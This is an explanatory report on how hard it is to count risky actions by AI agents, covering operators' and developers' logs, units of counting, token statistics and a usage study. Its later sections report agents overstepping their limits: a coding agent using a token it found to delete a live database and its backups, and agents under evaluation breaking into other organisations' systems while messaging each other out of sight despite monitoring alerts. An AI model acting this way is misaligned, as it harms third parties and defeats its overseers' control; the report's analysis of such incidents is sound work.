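# Who can see how many risky actions AI systems take

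## The parties behind an agent's action and why the total matters

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it run code, send messages, change files or place orders, whereas a plain language model only produces text. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) describes the shift from language models to agents as a move from "copilots", which produce content on request, to "autopilots", which carry out a task with little supervision. He dates OpenAI's first agent, which ordered groceries and booked flights through a web browser, to January 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. Of these, 24 had come out or gained major new abilities to act within the previous two years.

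Agents sometimes take risky actions, meaning actions that could do serious or irreversible harm if they went wrong, whether or not they do. Deleting a database is risky even when the database turns out to be junk. The total count is the number of risky actions of a given kind that all AI systems take in a given period, such as a year. It is hard to find out because several parties are involved in every action and each keeps a different part of the record.

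### One deletion from start to finish

Suppose a kitchen appliance retailer has built an assistant for its staff. The retailer is the operator, the organisation that builds or deploys an agent on top of a model. An employee, the user, asks the assistant to clear out old customer records.

The retailer's software adds standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends everything to a hosting platform, the cloud company or other service that runs the model. The developer, the organisation that trained the model, may be the same company as the hosting platform. The model returns a tool call, which is a request to use one of the listed tools, in this case to search for customers who have bought nothing in five years. The retailer's software runs the search and sends the result, 4,100 customers, back to the model. The model then returns a second tool call, to delete them.

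The tool call is only text, so nothing has been deleted yet. The retailer's software verifies that the employee's account has permission, then runs the deletion. The database confirms it, the software passes the confirmation to the model, and the model tells the employee that the clean-up is complete. Anyone counting risky actions must first decide whether this deletion is one action or 4,100.

Three weeks later, a repair firm that services the retailer's ten-year guarantees looks up a customer with a broken oven and finds no record of them. The repair firm is the affected third party because it had no part in the arrangement and has lost data it needed.

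Suppose everyone in this story kept whatever records they ordinarily could.

| Party | What its records would show | What they would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained and tested the model; the requests and responses as well, if it also hosts the model | Whether the deletion ran; possibly any trace of the request, if another company hosts the model |
| Hosting platform | The retailer's account, the time, the instructions, both tool calls, and any result the retailer's software sent back | Independent evidence that the records are gone; the repair firm's existence |
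| Operator (the retailer) | The instruction, the tool calls, the permission check, the deletion and its outcome | Similar deletions at other companies; the repair firm's reliance on the data, unless somebody wrote it down |
| User (the employee) | The instruction, the closing message, perhaps a list of the agent's steps | What the software did to the database underneath |
| Affected third party (the repair firm) | The missing customers and the date it noticed | That an agent was involved, which model it ran on, whose account and what instruction lay behind it |

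*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) is based on the split between the hosting platform and the repair firm. In the paper's setup, the company hosting the model sees only what crosses its own interface. It can see the account and the model calls, but not the agent's tools or anything the agent does outside. In the example, the platform has the confirmation of the deletion only because the retailer's software sent it. If the permission check had failed and the software had stopped, the platform's record would have ended at the same tool call.

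The victim can see the attack but may not know who is behind it. Chocron and colleagues point to the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its own evaluations. Nobody established that OpenAI's agents were responsible until the two investigations came together. A victim may not even suspect that an agent was involved. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the system is an AI for 21 of the 30 agents they studied. Agent identifiers, which would tell other parties that an agent is acting, are also far from universal.

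Even the user who starts the task sees only part of what the agent does. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a user who sees the result and the agent's log of its own steps, but neither shows what the programs the agent ran actually did.

That leaves the operator, whose records look the most complete. They may be for one agent doing one job, but *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) shows that they can be ambiguous when the same agent works on two jobs at once. The paper lists six log entries (four reads, a write and a post) spread over a file store, a chat service and a wiki. One can assign the entries to the two jobs by the chain of calls they belong to or by the tool involved, and both assignments fit exactly the same log. The proof assumes that nothing in the log ties an entry to the job that authorised it, which is normally the case, and the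 paper proposes recording that link when the agent acts. The operator can still count six actions, but whether an action such as a deletion was risky often depends on what it was for, which the log doesn't show. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that when several agents share a job, no single log holds the whole chain of reasoning.

Something close to the retailer's story happened on 24 April 2026. PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, was using Cursor, a coding agent that ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent deleted the company's production database and backups with one call to its cloud provider, Railway. Some rental firms then could not find the records of customers arriving to collect cars. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI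 wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine, so its request carried valid credentials, and Railway's system ran the deletion just as it would have for an ordinary script. Railway later recovered the data and put a 48-hour delay on such deletions. A service that handles agents and scripts identically will have a record of every deletion, but it cannot tell how many were made by agents unless something else in the requests identifies them.

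### What visibility means

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call what is missing in these cases "visibility", meaning information about "where, why, how, and by whom" AI agents are used. They apply the term to agents in use, including those an organisation builds and runs only for itself. They call whoever runs an AI system and serves it to users the "deployer", which covers both the hosting platform and the operator, and they say the deployer generally has access to all of the agent's outputs. In the kitchen retailer's case, the retailer has the tool calls, the closing message and the outcome of the deletion, but the hosting platform has the outcome only because the retailer's software passed it on. Staufer and colleagues say that when a product lets businesses assemble their own agents, the platform and the business customer jointly produce the agent, and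 neither can fully see the other's contribution.

Visibility can be confused with explainability, which is the ability to understand why a system produced a particular output. Either can exist without the other. An engineer might work out exactly why the model took "old" to mean five years without a purchase, but not know how many such deletions took place that week. A regulator might have a complete count of deletions without knowing why any of them happened.

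"Transparency" is much closer in meaning to "visibility". Chan and colleagues say they prefer "visibility" only because they believe it is somewhat more common in regulation. But many people use "transparency" to mean what companies publish about their products, roughly as *The 2025 AI Agent Index* does. For that index, Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on eight safety-related items for each of 30 agents and found none for 135 of the 240 items. Even if companies published every item, the public would know a good deal about how the agents are built and tested but would still have no count of the risky actions those agents took.

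### Events, actions and rates

Three quantities are easy to confuse. The first is the number of harmful events, such as lost databases or misdirected payments. The second is the number of risky actions, nearly all of which do no harm. The third is the rate, which is the average chance that a risky action ends in a harmful event.

> expected harmful events = risky actions × rate

The left-hand side does not determine the two terms on the right. Suppose agents' deletions cause ten serious losses in a year. Ten thousand deletions with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious loss would produce ten losses on average, and so would 100 million deletions with a 1 in 10 million chance. In the first case, the agents are bad at deleting things, and an operator whose agents had made a few thousand deletions would probably have had a serious loss already. In the second, each deletion is about as safe as anyone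 could reasonably ask, and the losses happen because there are so many deletions.

Incident reports count the actions that caused harm, but not the similar actions that didn't. A typical example is the PocketOS entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which records one deletion, the agent and model involved, and a 30-hour outage. It doesn't record how many databases agents deleted that day without anybody minding, and it could hardly do so, since nobody has a reason to report an uneventful deletion. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, has the same limit. It samples public disclosures rather than agent runs and rarely includes cases where safeguards worked, and its discussion of limits states that none of its counts estimates how common failures are.

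The reports don't even give a full count of events. Incident databases depend on the press, so they miss whatever the press misses and lean towards large companies in the English-speaking world, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) finds that the public databases also lack the activity logs, system details and information about the tools involved that are needed to trace an event back to the actions before it.

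This makes trends hard to interpret. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) separates three things that a raw incident count mixes together: how likely people are to notice and report an incident, how much people use the systems, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. If reports double in a year, journalists may have become keener to report incidents, use may have doubled while the systems stayed as safe as before, or the systems may have become less safe. Epidemiologists have the same problem with case counts and deal with it by looking for a denominator. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries this for AI. It starts from the AI Incident Database, which held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. It then corrects for late reporting, adjusts for changes in public attention using search trends, and turns counts into rates using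 proxies for the amount of use.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that crash counts for self-driving cars are not estimates of risk until someone defines the exposure behind them, and that because severe crashes are rare, it takes hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate a difference in safety. For cars, the denominator is miles driven, which odometers record. The equivalent for agents would be the total count of risky actions.

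### Why a negligible risk adds up

An operator may see little reason to care about the total if its own agents are safe enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a certain kind of action has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing serious harm, and that an operator's agents take 20,000 such actions a year. The operator should expect 20,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.002 harmful events a year, or one every 500 years. Very few businesses would spend money to reduce that risk, and it is hard to say they should.

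Suppose there are 50,000 operators like this one. Together they take a billion such actions a year, and the expected number of harmful events is 100. Each operator is still right that its own risk is negligible. What this implies for anyone's responsibility is a separate question. A hundred harmful events may not be too many, since the billion actions presumably also did some good. But weighing the harm against the good requires some idea of the total, which an operator can't work out from its own expected 0.002 harmful events a year.

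The expected number of events is the sum of the individual chances, whether or not the actions are independent. They plainly aren't, since nearly all the agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* rely on just three families of models, and Chan and colleagues warn that agents built on the same components may share the same weaknesses.

The connections change how much the yearly number of events varies. If the actions are independent, nearly every year has between about 80 and 120 events. Suppose instead that all the operators use a model with one shared flaw, which has no effect in 99 years out of 100 and causes 10,000 events in the remaining one. The average is still 100 a year, but a typical year would have no events, and the incident databases would stay empty while the same billion risky actions went ahead.

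A single operator also can't check the rate from its own experience. In the independent case, ten years of records cover 200,000 actions. At a rate of 1 in 10 million, the chance of no harmful event in those ten years is about 98%. If the true rate were ten times higher, at 1 in a million, the chance would still be about 82%. So an operator with ten flawless years can infer very little about which of the two rates is the true one. Across all 50,000 operators, the difference is between 100 harmful events a year and 1,000.

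## What counts as one risky action

A figure such as a 1 in 10 million chance of harm per action is usable only if everyone agrees on what counts as one action. The parties currently count in different units, mostly because each counts whatever its own systems record.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to clear the old drafts out of a shared folder. The agent sends a deletion command to the storage service, but it fails because the agent misspelt the folder's name. The second attempt fails because a colleague has locked the folder. The third attempt works and removes 400 files. The model's developer, which also hosts the model here, sees three tool calls. The operator has a record of one job, the storage service has a record of 400 deletions, and the employee remembers making one request.

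### The candidate units

| Unit | What it is | Number in the example | Who can count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A small piece of text that a model reads or writes | Probably thousands | Hosting platform |
| Tool call | One request by the model to use a tool | 3 | Hosting platform, operator |
| Turn | Everything the agent does from when it starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it | 1 | Operator |
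| Session | One continuous exchange between user and agent, often several turns | 1 | Operator; the hosting platform if the product is its own |
| Task | The job the user wants done, which may take several sessions | 1 | User; the operator if its software tracks jobs |
| Decision | A choice that settles what is done or how | At least 2 | Anyone who has the transcript and is willing to judge |
| Effect | A change in the world outside the agent | 400 | Storage service; sometimes the operator |

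An English word is usually one token and a Chinese character one or two, according to People's Daily (人民日报, 2026). Hosting platforms count tokens because they charge by them. Tool calls are nearly as easy to count, but turns and sessions are harder, because a session's requests can arrive separately with nothing to link them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) gives this difficulty as the company's reason for counting single tool calls on its public interface.

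Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 of them. A typical session has about four turns, and each user message sets off around 10 actions on average and sometimes over 100. A session therefore contains about 40 actions, but it could easily contain five or several hundred.

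Logs don't mark decisions, so finding them requires reading the transcript. Anthropic had a model do this and separate planning decisions (what to do) from execution decisions (how to do it). On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. In the example, the employee decided to remove the old drafts, and the agent decided which files those were.

The storage provider is the party most certain to know about all 400 files. But Chan and colleagues point out that a tool's provider sees only the outputs that concern its own service. The storage provider wouldn't see the employee's request, so it couldn't tell whether the agent had deleted the right files.

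### Which number a risk estimate needs

The count of actions and the rate of harm have to be in the same unit. Suppose jobs like this one each take three tool calls and remove 400 files, and one job in 10,000 goes seriously wrong. The rate is then 1 in 10,000 per job, 1 in 30,000 per tool call and 1 in 4 million per file. Multiplying any of these rates by the matching count gives 0.0001 expected events for the job. But multiplying the developer's rate per tool call by the storage service's count of files gives 400 ÷ 30,000, or about 0.013, which is 133 times too high.

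Even if a unit is used consistently, it only works for the estimate if each additional unit means one more chance for something to go wrong. Tool calls may not meet this condition. Suppose next year's model gets the command right first time, so the number of tool calls falls by two-thirds. Anyone who still applied the old rate per call would report that the risk had also fallen by two-thirds, although the agents were deleting exactly the same files.

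The number of risky actions in a job depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose an agent deleting 400 files has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing the wrong folder. That is one risky action, because a single choice determines whether all 400 files are wrong. If the agent instead judges each file separately, with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of misjudging each one, the job contains 400 risky actions. The expected number of wrongly deleted files is 0.04 in both cases, but the folder mistake loses all 400 files in one job in 10,000, while the file mistake loses something in about one job in 25, nearly always a single file.

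All three attempts matter if the concern is how an agent responds to being blocked. After finding the folder locked, it might search for an administrator's password and use it. Each failed attempt is an opportunity for the agent to do something like this, so the count has to include the two attempts that deleted nothing. If the concern is that the employee asked for the wrong thing, the relevant count is the number of requests, which is one.

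### What makes an action risky

Even if people agree on the unit, they may disagree about which actions to count. The two failed commands put no files at risk, so an estimate of lost files should exclude them. But they belong in an estimate of how often agents try to delete things, which a developer might want to know about its model.

It isn't always clear whether an action went through. An agent that orders a £900 payment and gets no reply may order it again. If the first payment had gone through, the agent's log shows one failure and one success, but the bank's records show two payments to the supplier, totalling £1,800. The hosting platform may be unable to check which is right. Anthropic, for example, says it can't determine whether the financial trades Claude orders are executed.

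Whether an action affects a real system also matters. Consider a command that deletes a hospital's table of patient allergies. A programmer might run it several times a day in a test copy filled with invented patients, rebuilding the table each time. In the live system, a nurse could then open a patient's record and see no mention of a penicillin allergy. The command can be identical in both cases, because the operator's settings determine which database it reaches. Someone who sees only the command would have to count both deletions or neither. Tests can also cause harm, though, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an evaluation.

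Whether an action can be reversed depends partly on the kind of action, since a draft can be restored and an email can't be unsent, but at least as much on where the action is taken. TinyFish's *Commit distance*, a company blog post rather than a piece of research, says it depends on the other parties involved and the means available for repair. For example, Railway now has a 48-hour delay in place, so the command that caused the PocketOS deletion, sent by the same model, would be easy to cancel during that time.

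The delay only helps if someone notices the problem in time. In the story of the kitchen retailer, the repair firm discovered the missing customers after three weeks. Getting the data back also doesn't undo everything that happened in the meantime, such as customers being left waiting for their rental cars. An action is probably best called reversible when someone can undo it with acceptable effort and expense before it does serious harm, and is likely to notice that they need to. By that standard, an email with the wrong meeting time is fairly reversible, unlike one that sends a patient's test results to the wrong person.

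Some actions are harmless alone but harmful together. Suppose a personnel manager asks an agent to read a spreadsheet of salaries, and later asks it to post a summary of the team's costs to a channel that the whole company reads. If the summary includes the salaries, the two actions together are a leak, but someone who checks one action at a time may find nothing to count. Checking combinations is much more work, because a session with 40 actions contains 780 pairs, almost all of them meaningless.

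A sequence can also span many companies. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them and makes the hiring decision. Rejecting an applicant is ordinary, but they suggest that the most severe consequences of a bias may be apparent only when someone looks at the use of such agents across companies in aggregate.

Finally, the same kind of action can be ordinary in one setting and dangerous in another, which is a problem for any simple list of risky actions. Moving a container is routine in a warehouse, but Anthropic found a group of tool calls that involved moving containers of metallic sodium, which reacts violently with water, in a laboratory. TinyFish reports that GitLab, a platform for software developers, controls agents' tools by whether a call reads, writes or deletes. These categories are easy to apply and count, but reading a stranger's medical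 file is usually worse than deleting a temporary file.

### Tokens, revenue and users as substitutes

Risky actions are hard to count, but tokens are already counted and might serve as a rough substitute. China publishes a national figure. Liu Liehong, the head of China's National Data Administration, put daily use at 140 trillion tokens in March 2026, according to an article on the website of the Fujian provincial government (2026). The figure was 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and just over 1 trillion at the start of that year. *指数级增长 2025年我国词元调用量约21100万亿* (刘 and 刘, 2026), a report for the state broadcaster CCTV, gives a total of about 21,100 trillion for 2025.

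It is less clear how the Administration arrives at these figures. The annual total comes from the report on its national data survey, which follows the rules in the National Data Administration's (国家数据局) *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025). Once a year, government bodies, research laboratories, state-owned companies and firms above certain revenue thresholds fill in forms about the previous year. The threshold for firms that provide data and AI services is 20 million yuan. These firms report how many large models they have and how many times a week the models are used, but the forms have no question about tokens. The total presumably comes from another source or from later forms, and the CCTV report doesn't specify which.

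The published numbers also look a little odd together. A total of 21,100 trillion averages about 58 trillion a day. CCTV calls the growth exponential, but steady exponential growth from 1 trillion to 100 trillion would average only about 21 trillion a day. Either most of the growth came early in the year or the figures don't all measure the same thing. *2026年中国词元经济产业链全景分析报告* (2026), by the market-research firm iiMedia Research, gives a 2025 total that is 17% higher.

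More recent figures are even less reliable. TechNode, a trade publication, cites the Chinese site IT Home in reporting more than 500 trillion tokens a day as of June 2026. That figure isn't official, and in September Xing (邢, 2026), writing in *China City News*, still used March's figure of 140 trillion.

Even if the figure of 140 trillion tokens a day is exactly right, it doesn't show how many tokens agents used, how many tool calls they made, how many of those calls were carried out, or what the calls did. If a deletion job takes 50,000 tokens, 140 trillion tokens would be enough for 2.8 billion deletion jobs a day, but the total could be the same if everyone used their tokens to summarise documents and no agent deleted anything.

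The growth in tokens is no easier to interpret. TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) notes that a single instruction to an agent can trigger several calls to the model. Agents also tend to reread what has happened so far at each step. Suppose an agent starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions and must read 1,000 more tokens at each step than at the last. It would read 65,000 tokens over 10 steps and 230,000 over 20, so twice as many actions would use about three and a half times as many tokens.

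The mix of uses is also changing. Xing quotes An Xiaopeng, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, as saying that agents' token use overtook people's direct use in February 2026 and was five times as large by August. If that held for the whole country, agents' share of all tokens would have risen from half to five-sixths in six months. Even if the total had stayed constant, systems that can act would have used two-thirds more tokens.

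Tokens can be quite a good proxy within one business that keeps doing the same thing. Xinhua's *Smart economy gains steam in China as token calls skyrocket* (2026) describes a data company whose daily tokens rose from just under 3 billion to nearly 12 billion in four months, while its daily orders rose from under 70,000 to over 280,000. The company used roughly 43,000 tokens per order at both the start and the end of that period. Nobody has such a ratio for a whole country, and even someone who used this one to estimate the company's orders would still have to find out what fraction of them involved anything risky.

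Revenue has the further problem that it depends on prices. Xing quotes an official as saying that a million tokens may be worth a few yuan in general conversation and ten to several hundred times as much in medicine or finance. Revenue could rise because agents were doing more dangerous work, or because the same work had become more expensive. It could also fall while the number of actions rose, if prices dropped fast enough.

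Counting users ignores how much each of them delegates. Anthropic found that in Claude Code, a typical message from a novice sets off about five actions, while one from an expert sets off about 12. The number of actions could therefore more than double just because existing users became better at using the product.

### One unit or several

The main argument for a common unit is that people could compare and add up counts from different companies. If one company reports sessions and another reports tool calls, nobody can tell which has more activity or what the total is. The tool call is probably the best unit, because hosting platforms can count tool calls without knowing how their customers built their agents.

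Counting each call as one action has faults. A coding job with hundreds of small edits counts for far more than a bank transfer that takes one call. An operator could also cut its count from 400 to 1, without making anything safer, by having its agent delete a folder with one command instead of deleting each file separately. Miles driven have similar faults, since a mile on an empty motorway is not the same as a mile past a school when children are leaving, but they are still useful for comparing cars.

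The alternative is to count different things for different harms.

| Harm | What to count | Who is likely to have the record |
|---|---|---|
| Lost data | Deletions carried out on live data, and the number of records each removed | Operator, storage service |
| Lost money | Payments made, and their amounts | Operator, bank |
| Leaked information | Messages that reached people not entitled to the contents | Operator, sometimes the recipient |
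| Unfair hiring | Applicants rejected, by group | Employer |

These counts don't add up to a single number, and each requires different parties to cooperate. Someone also has to decide in advance which harms to look for, so an unexpected kind of harm would go uncounted. A count of all tool calls would at least include the actions that led to it.

Separate counts still seem better for estimating harm, because no single rate could sensibly apply to a payment, a deletion and a rejected job application. Tool calls would remain useful as a rough measure of how much agents are doing. Within one kind of harm, there is often no need to choose just one unit. An operator could record two failed attempts, one completed deletion and 400 files in one log line, and anyone estimating the risk could use whichever number fits the mistake they are worried about.

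## What the model's developer can see

An operator's log covers only that operator's agents. A developer that also hosts its model receives requests from thousands of operators in much the same form, so those requests are an obvious place to start counting risky actions. If another company hosts the model, the requests go to that company, and the developer may see none of them.

### What arrives with each request

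Operators' software reaches a model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, usually over the internet. With each request, the developer receives all the text the model needs to answer. Its servers also automatically record some telemetry, such as the account and the time. In the kitchen retailer story, the request that led to the deletion would have given the developer roughly the following.

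| Item | In the retailer's case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The retailer's | Which employee asked |
| Time | When the request arrived | When the deletion ran, if it did |
| Length | The number of tokens in and out, for the bill | What the tokens were for |
| Tool definitions | A search tool and a deletion tool, with descriptions that the retailer wrote | What the tools really do |
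| Prompt | The standing instructions, the employee's message and the 4,100 customers that the search found | What the employee meant by "old", and who else needs the data |
| Response | A tool call to delete those customers | Whether the retailer's software carried it out |
| Safety labels | Probably none | Whether a well-meant request was a mistake |

How long the developer keeps any of this depends largely on its contract with the retailer.

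The tool definitions are the closest thing to a list of what an agent could do. A developer could search them for words like "delete" or "pay" and count the accounts whose agents have those powers, even before the agents use them. But the operator chooses the words, and a tool called "delete" may only move files to a bin. Coding agents often have a general tool that runs whatever command the model writes. Its definition is the same whether the agent lists the files in a folder or wipes the disk, so a person or a program has to read the command to tell the two apart.

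Safety labels come from classifiers, automatic systems that mark text as likely to involve, for example, a cyberattack. OpenAI uses such systems on its standard service for customers to block dangerous cybersecurity tasks before they reach the model. These classifiers are meant to catch people who want to do harm. They would normally not flag an employee who wants to tidy up a database, and they would probably not have flagged the user at PocketOS. A count of safety labels therefore mostly measures suspected misuse, and it would leave out nearly all the deletions, payments and emails that could go wrong by accident.

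The model usually retains nothing from one request to the next, so the operator's software sends the whole conversation again each time. The retailer's clean-up takes three requests, one each for the search, the deletion and the closing message. The database's confirmation reaches the developer only in the third. If the retailer's software had displayed the word "Done" itself, it would not have sent the third request, and the developer would not have received the confirmation.

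The repetition also makes it easy to overcount actions. In a session with 40 tool calls, one per response, the first call reappears in the next 40 prompts, the second in the next 39, and so on, for a total of 820 copies. Counting only the calls in the responses gives the correct total of 40.

### Sessions and single requests

The model's developer can probably link requests easily in a simple case like the retailer's, where each of the three requests begins with the text of the one before. But matching text this way can miss links when an agent's software shortens old messages to save tokens, or divides a job among several agents that each start with a fresh prompt. It can also link separate runs by mistake, since a job that runs on a timer may begin with identical words every morning. Anthropic has no reliable way to link requests on its API, so it counts single tool calls. It can look back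 at the conversation that led to each call, but it can't see what the agent did next.

Because Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the model it runs on, it can see when a user lets the agent run without approving each action, when the user interrupts, and how long the agent works in between. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turn off manual approval entirely in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they have stopped checking every step and instead intervene when something looks wrong.

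That may well be right, but users interrupt only 9% of turns, and the figures don't show whether those are the turns that matter. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Someone estimating the risk of data loss would want to know whether a deletion came just after a person approved it or 40 minutes into a turn that nobody was watching. Anthropic can find this out directly in Claude Code, but it has to guess from the text of the request when another company has built the agent on the API.

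Nearly everyone who uses Claude Code uses it for programming, so the results may not apply to agents that do other work, such as paying invoices. The number of users also doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and an average can change when new people join, even if nobody changes how they work.

How much a model's developer can see depends heavily on whose product the agent is. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent was Cursor's product running Anthropic's model, so Anthropic presumably received a series of requests from Cursor's account. If PocketOS had been using Claude Code, Anthropic could have followed the same session from the first message to the founder's last question.

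### Anthropic's sample of a million tool calls

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, is Anthropic's study of whole sessions in Claude Code and of a wide range of agents on the API. The API part covers 998,481 tool calls, sampled at random from thousands of customers' traffic in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude read each call together with the conversation that led to it, then scored it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and 10 means it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent seems to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means it seems to be working independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores in each.

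| Cluster | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building hidden ways to steal access keys into software | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Fetching patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Most clusters are at the low end of the risk scale. Anthropic advises readers to treat the scores as comparisons, not exact measurements, but even some of the comparisons are odd. For example, trading cryptocurrency without supervision was rated only slightly riskier than reminding people about a meeting, which is surprising unless Claude suspected that many of the trades weren't real. Differences within a cluster also don't show up in the averages. Most of the medical records, for instance, may have gone to the patient's own doctor and a few to someone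 with no right to see them.

There is no score at which an action becomes risky, so the study doesn't give the share of actions that are. It does give three other shares:

- 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule that a human must approve certain actions.
- 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, for example because they sent an email to a customer.

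The last of these is the closest to a share of risky actions, but it is still a poor estimate. Most emails to customers do no harm, and a reversible action can do a lot of harm before anyone reverses it.

The 73% figure for human involvement could be too high or too low. When Anthropic checked Claude's work by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it had found no human involved, but it sometimes found one who wasn't there. A prompt can contain a person's words without that person having any control, as when an agent moderates comments on a website. Anthropic therefore calls its estimates an upper bound. But it also says that customers may have people who review an agent's work later, which the API wouldn't show. So 73% is an upper bound only on the involvement visible in the text, and the true figure could be higher if many customers review work this way.

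People were also less involved in harder work. They were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as changing one line of code, and in 67% of calls on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws.

Anthropic could not tell real actions from simulated ones. It believes that many of the apparent data thefts were evaluations, in which somebody was testing whether the model would steal data. People who test models set up dangerous situations, so the riskiest clusters probably have the largest proportion of simulated actions.

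Long jobs also count more than short ones because they contain more calls. Suppose a coding agent makes 99 small edits and then publishes the result, while a customer-service agent looks up two orders and then sends an email. Each job has one irreversible action, but that is 1% of the first job's calls and 33% of the second's. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls in the sample. If other industries start using agents as much, the irreversible share could rise well above 0.8% even if no agent acts more recklessly.

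Rare uses may be missing altogether. A use that makes up one in 10 million tool calls has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of this size. If it did appear, Anthropic's software would probably remove it from the results, since it excludes clusters with too few distinct calls or too few customers. The exclusion protects customers' privacy, because describing a cluster with only one customer might reveal what that customer is doing. But someone worried about a small number of very dangerous agents would want to know about those clusters. Privacy is also why Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying conversations to check whether Claude had classified them correctly.

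Finally, the study covers one developer. Agents that run on other companies' models may do different work and have different safeguards.

### What 0.8% does and doesn't give

In a sample of 998,481 calls, 0.8% is about 8,000. The number of irreversible actions across the whole API depends on its traffic, which Anthropic doesn't give. If customers made 100 million tool calls in a month, 0.8% would be 800,000, and if they made 10 billion, it would be 80 million. Had the study included the monthly number of tool calls, readers could have made a rough estimate of the total for Anthropic's API. Anthropic could presumably work out the true number from its own servers, but it may not want competitors to know it.

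That total would still depend on how well Claude can recognise an irreversible action. With a sample this large, random sampling error is only about 0.02 percentage points either way. Mistakes in classification could matter far more, because nearly all the calls are reversible. If Claude caught every irreversible call but also wrongly marked 1 in 200 of the reversible ones, those mistakes alone would make up about 0.5% of all calls. The true share would then be about 0.3%, less than half the measured figure, and most of the 8,000 would be false alarms. This error rate is only an illustration, and Anthropic did check its classifications where it could.

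Other published work on usage measures different things. Anthropic cites a 2025 analysis of data from Perplexity, an AI search company, in which Yang and colleagues found that people mostly used its agents for productivity and learning. This shows what people use the agents for, but not how risky the agents' actions are, because a category like "productivity" could include both reading a calendar and deleting everything in it.

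OpenAI has measured something closer to risky actions, though only in its own training. It reviewed the written reasoning of models in one training run to see how often agents communicated with each other without permission. The overall rate stayed about the same during the run, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply, which the overall rate alone would not have shown. These figures are also rates rather than totals, although the company certainly could have counted the cases.

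### How quickly developers noticed what their own agents did

A developer can see much more of its own tests than of its customers' agents. It chooses the task, has no customer's privacy to protect, and can keep every record as long as it likes. In 2026 several developers found that agents they were training or testing had got into other organisations' systems without permission. These incidents show how much a developer notices when it has access to nearly everything.

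| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When those affected heard from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, which announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it | 20 July | 20 July |
| Medicare statistics portal in Australia (OpenAI) | 19 June, Australian time | OpenAI, in a later review | By 12 August | OpenAI sent an email on 10 September, and the agency saw it on 11 September |
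| Three organisations (Anthropic) | April at the earliest | Anthropic, in a later review | 24 July | 27 July, though Anthropic had not yet reached one of the three by 30 July |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Unclear | Late July at the latest | Google has confirmed that they know, but the reports give no date |

The table contains only incidents that somebody eventually found, so it can't show how often nobody notices at all.

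#### Hugging Face

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. According to its technical report of August 2026, an internal team noticed around 26 May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Another alert on 5 July led them to take a compromised system offline. The evaluations started again on 7 July, and four days later agents broke into Hugging Face.

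On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether any of OpenAI's data had been affected. A further alert on 19 July started the investigation that found the link. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had obtained, but when they asked Hugging Face to cancel them, it had already cancelled two while responding to the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

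OpenAI had noticed something wrong on four occasions before it knew that its agents had attacked anyone. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to spot some of the signs and to act on others. The staff who responded in early July found a compromised system and treated it as a security problem. The leaders responsible for incident response did not realise then that the agents had built themselves a message board, or why it mattered.

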